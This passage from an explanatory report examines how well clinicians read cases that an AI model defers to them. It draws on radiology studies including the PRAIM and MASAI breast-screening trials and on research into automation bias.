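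A 2026 test on chest X-rays by Sun and colleagues was less encouraging. They used 324 films that several radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Different radiologists had read different films, so the researchers pooled their answers into a single artificial reader. The model alone was right on 92.0% of findings, and the unaided reader on 91.9%. A learned rule that chose between them was also right on 92.0%. The researchers suspect that the rule overfitted the small dataset.

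Sun and colleagues raised accuracy to 97.5% by adding a third choice, the radiologists' readings with AI assistance, although those readings alone were right only 92.3% of the time. The three-way rule did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, so it needed no information about the individual film. The two-way rule could also have chosen by finding, and it is unclear why it gained nothing. They repeated the comparison on two larger collections, where both kinds of rule beat the model and the reader, but they had to simulate the AI and the assisted readings.

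## What clinicians do with the cases handed to them

Tests on recorded readings assume that a radiologist would read deferred films as well as she read the same films in her ordinary work. But with deferral, the films she receives are harder and more of them show disease. She also knows that the model deferred them, and some systems show her the model's prediction. Any of these differences can change her accuracy, as can the fatigue discussed earlier.

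### A different mix of films

Deferred cases can be much harder than average. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) measured this on a non-clinical task, deciding whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. The volunteers who had labelled the collection each matched the consensus about 96% of the time. A rule with two cut-offs deferred about 1% of the photographs. The model was right on 58% of these and 98% of the rest.

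The researchers then recruited 198 people online to judge 80 of the deferred photographs. With no message from the system, they were right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy probably fell from 96% partly because these recruits had little practice. But they also did worse on the photographs the model got wrong. When they could not see its answer, they were right on 51% of those photographs and 66% of the ones it classified correctly.

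A hospital can account for the difficulty of deferred cases without a new experiment by counting only a reader's past answers on films that the rule would defer, as the tests of CoDoC did. Accounting for a change in how common disease is among those cases is harder. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the size of this change. In this large German breast screening study, known as PRAIM, the model tagged 262,055 of 461,818 exams as normal. Radiologists found 45 cancers among those exams and 2,836 among the rest. If they had read only the rest, they would have seen a cancer in about 14 of every 1,000 exams instead of 6.

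That should affect how they read. Suppose a certain faint patch is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. By Bayes' rule, a woman with the patch has an 11% chance of cancer if she comes from a group where 6 in 1,000 women have it, and a 22% chance if 14 in 1,000 do. A radiologist who recalls women whenever the chance exceeds 15% would recall a woman with the patch in the second group but not in the first. She is right to do so, but her sensitivity will be higher and her specificity lower in the second group. None of the experiments described below varied only the share of cases with disease, so they cannot show how much readers actually change their decisions in response to it.

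Loss of practice is a slower problem. In PRAIM, leaving the normal-tagged exams unread would have removed 57% of the radiologists' exams but under 2% of the cancers they found. They would have lost more than half their practice at recognising healthy tissue but almost none at recognising cancer, which might make them quicker to suspect disease. A system that also decides the most suspicious exams by itself, as Leibig and colleagues tested on recorded readings, would remove the obvious cancers too. To notice a decline, a hospital would have to keep testing its readers on ordinary films, because their results on deferred films could change for other reasons.

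### Telling the clinician that the model has deferred

In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, each participant judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions. Participants saw nothing about the model, a message that it had deferred, its prediction, or both the message and the prediction. The model had deferred all 80 photographs, but nobody told the participants this. The table gives the share of correct answers. The two approximate figures are calculated from averages that the researchers report.

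| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred improved their accuracy by about three points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the message to mean the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not record how long anyone looked. They also doubt that the result would hold for other datasets or for people with more expertise, although the message did help two wildlife experts who took the same test.

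The clinical evidence is less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to breathe well enough. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have several at once. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients, with a chest X-ray and laboratory results, and chose treatments for each cause. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to set the reference standard.

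Every clinician began with three cases without AI, then saw six more with a model's score for each of the three causes. Of the clinicians, 125 saw all the scores, and the other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of the scores most likely to mislead. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, so the test measures clinicians' reactions and not the quality of a deferral rule. The table covers only decisions where the model's score was misleading.

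| | Correct decisions | Treated without needing it | Not treated despite needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Score hidden, deferral announced | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the misleading scores returned unnecessary treatment to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed 11 percentage points higher, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which was not statistically significant, but a loss of that size would matter. In the earlier invented example, a radiologist who was right on 90% of 300 deferred films gave the system 42 more correct answers than the model alone. If the announcement lowered her accuracy by seven percentage points, that gain would halve.

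Before they could continue, the clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it to mean that the patient did not. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the clinicians thought more readily of the conditions whose scores were displayed than of the one whose score was hidden. That could explain part of the difference from the Serengeti experiment, where participants had only one question to answer about each photograph. A chest X-ray system that covers 14 findings and defers on one of them would put radiologists in the clinicians' more difficult position.

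Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. This is a hint that training helps, but the second group also contained more physicians, men and older people, and the study was too small to compare subgroups properly. Another weakness is that the cases without AI always came first, so haste or boredom later in the survey could have caused some of the extra misses. Misses rose by about as much in the group that saw every score.

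### Showing the clinician the model's answer

A deferral system can hide the model's answer or show it as advice. In the Serengeti experiment, showing the answer did harm. Seeing the prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to how often people already agreed with the model. They agreed on 70% of the photographs it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so correct predictions had fewer answers to change.

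The researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right on half of them. If clinicians kept reacting to the predictions in the same way, showing them the prediction would help only where the model was right on more than about 63% of deferred cases. A deferral rule that works as intended hands clinicians the cases on which the model is weak, so the model's predictions on those cases are likely to be poor.

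*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied it in radiologists with little, moderate and long experience. According to HealthDay (2023), 27 radiologists were given a system's suggestions as they rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but some of the later ones were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were prone to the bias, so a hospital cannot avoid it simply by sending deferred cases to its senior staff.

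A later experiment suggests how the bias works. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI indicated that a mammogram with cancer was clear. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Some of these readers therefore hardly looked at the tumour, rather than weighing it against the AI's advice and deciding wrongly.

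Radiologists can also underuse good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have, both or neither. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not. The researchers attribute this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own evidence.

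Suppose disease and health are equally likely beforehand. Dr A estimates a 40% chance of disease from her own reading, which is odds of 2 to 3, and the model estimates 90%, or 9 to 1. If the two estimates are independent, multiplying their odds gives 6 to 1, or an 86% chance of disease. If she mistakenly gives the model's evidence half its proper weight, she multiplies her odds by 3, the square root of 9, and arrives at 67%.

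Suppose she and the model both estimate the chance at 80% because both rely on the same shadow. The model's answer adds no information, so the chance is still 80%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. This double counting makes her more confident in the errors they share, whereas underweighting the model's answer wastes information she lacks.

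Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, the best design gives cases either to the model or to a human, and rarely to a human with the model's help. This supports deferral, particularly deferral that hides the model's answer. A version of the paper dated August 2026 (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) keeps the finding about both mistakes. The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, who took part in the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol use the same reasoning in a commentary. They want radiologists and AI to divide the work instead of merging their judgements, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*.

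Two studies, however, found some benefit from AI assistance. On the 324 chest X-rays described earlier, Sun and colleagues' rule improved accuracy only when it could also choose an AI-assisted reading. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy in a fact-checking task was to automate the cases on which the AI was confident and give people the rest along with the AI's prediction. This seems to contradict the Serengeti result. The results may differ because a probability near 50% shows people that the AI is unsure, whereas "no animal present" does not. In any case, showing people the predictions in the fact-checking task added a negligible amount to the gain from selective automation.

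### Differences between radiologists

Averages hide large differences in how individuals respond to advice. Yu and colleagues asked radiologists for the probability of each finding, from 0 to 100, and measured how far each answer was from the reference. Without AI, each radiologist's average error was between 6 and 14 points. AI assistance reduced this error by up to 1.4 points for some radiologists and increased it by up to 1.3 for others.

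Nothing the researchers knew about a radiologist predicted the effect of AI help, including years of experience, a speciality in chest imaging, earlier use of AI tools and unaided accuracy. The result for unaided accuracy is surprising, since weaker readers would seem to have the most to gain. An ordinary analysis of the same data does show them gaining most, but only because someone who reads badly by chance on a few unaided films will probably do better on the next reading with or without help. The pattern vanished when Yu and colleagues measured unaided accuracy on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another.

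The accuracy of the AI's advice mattered more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI was within 20 points of the reference, but grew by 17 points when the AI was off by more than 80. Such large AI mistakes were very rare, with 371 readings against about 176,000 in the accurate group, but the increase in error shows that radiologists often failed to recognise them. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response in a realistic trial before deciding who should get AI assistance.

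Pooled studies do not identify a group that reliably benefits from AI assistance either. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement for junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior clinicians with AI did worse than senior ones with AI after accounting for the type of scan, but that comparison doesn't show which group gained more from AI.

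### AI in breast screening programmes

Results from working clinics are better than these experiments might suggest. PRAIM followed women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Germany. Radiologists who chose to use the AI software saw a "normal" tag on exams that the model rated clearly unsuspicious. For exams rated highly suspicious, the software showed an alert only after the radiologist had recorded a normal reading. The alert marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

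| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| DCIS | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists with AI found 17.6% more cancers than those without it, and did not recall more women. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, some of which might never have caused harm, and the rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. It will take two or three years of follow-up to learn whether fewer interval cancers appear.

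Radiologists decided which exams went into the AI group, and their choices were far from random. Some read the normal-tagged exams in the AI software and switched to another program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images at once. The researchers had to abandon their planned analysis and adjust for who read each exam and whether the model had tagged it. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI than without it (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). Several alternative methods of adjustment gave similar results, but the comparison is still weaker than a randomised one.

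In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts from the model and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts marked real cancers. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read exams the model had tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds for exams with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged exams are easier, so the tag may not explain the whole difference. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of the tagged exams for discussion with colleagues, and 20 of those turned out to show cancer.

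MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to AI-supported mammography screening or standard double reading. According to Lund University, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious findings for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the trial randomised 105,934 women, and interval cancers appeared in 1.55 per 1,000 of those screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 of those with double reading.

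ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction. In numbers of women it is about 82 against 93, a gap that chance could easily produce. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and Epocrates gives a sensitivity of 73.8% for standard reading, significantly lower than with AI. Earlier analyses, as ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises them, found 29% more cancers with AI and 44% less reading work. Taken together, these figures imply a sensitivity of about 80% with AI.

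MASAI avoids much of the verification bias found in archives, because a missed cancer that later causes symptoms counts against whichever workflow missed it. However, learned deferral does not explain the success of MASAI or PRAIM. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both studies, so coverage, the share of cases the model decides alone, was zero. The software applied fixed thresholds to the model's score and did not estimate when a particular radiologist would be right. MASAI rationed second opinions by reserving the second radiologist for the women at highest risk. Radiologists in both studies also saw the model's findings, whereas the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports keeping human and model separate.

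Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged exams, which is the closest either study comes to deferral. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls to 32.6 per 1,000, with detection almost unchanged at 6.7 per 1,000. But the calculation again relies on recorded readings, so it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams as they did before, even with cancer more than twice as common among them.

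Thresholds set on archived cases can also be wrong for live use. The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* ran a model at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases without letting it affect care. The scores differed enough from those in the archive that researchers had to reset the cut-off. In a deferral system, a similar shift would change which cases reach the clinicians and how many.

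### False assurance and blame

A hospital that defers doubtful films can assure patients that a radiologist reads every case the model is unsure about. Jabbour and colleagues object to treating deferral as safe by default, and note that other researchers already call it a "first-class safety mechanism". The hospital's assurance may be worth little, because the radiologist receives the films that people read worst, perhaps next to an answer that draws her attention away from the tumour, and she never sees the model's confident mistakes. The assurance does harm if it makes others less careful, for instance if the hospital accepts a weaker model or stops following up the patients whom the model cleared.

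Deferral can also shift blame onto clinicians. Suppose Dr A misses a faint tumour on a deferred mammogram. Engineers chose the threshold that sent it to her, the manufacturer worded the message on her screen, and the hospital decided how many films she had to read that afternoon, but only her name is on the report. A legal duty of human oversight could make this worse if a manufacturer can meet it by pointing to a clinician who had little chance of catching the error. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggests that automation bias may weaken when users feel accountable for their decisions, are shown probabilities, and are taught how the system reaches its results. Feeling accountable may well make Dr A look longer at a film, but it will not give her more time to read them all or let her see those the system never sent her.

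One reply is that this objection applies to oversight that nobody has designed or tested. PRAIM's alert appears only after the radiologist has committed to a reading, so it cannot influence her first look, and it led to 204 diagnoses that radiologists might otherwise have missed. PRAIM's radiologists also had training on the tags and alerts before they used them. In MASAI, radiologists with AI did at least as well as two radiologists without it, on an outcome that matters to patients. These are good reasons to think that people can supervise a model usefully. But a person read every image in these programmes, so a deferral system would need its own test to justify the same confidence.

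A hospital could run such a test by mixing archived films with known outcomes into the deferred cases and comparing how radiologists read them with and without the message. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed disease from 31% to 42%, as Jabbour and colleagues found, it would need about 300 readings of films with disease under each condition. Archived films are the practical choice because, among exams like those PRAIM's model did not tag as normal, 14 in 1,000 showed cancer, and at that rate it would take about 21,000 exams to supply 300 with cancer. The results would also help assign blame, because if most of the department misses the same deferred films when the message is on the screen, the fault probably lies with the design and not with Dr A.
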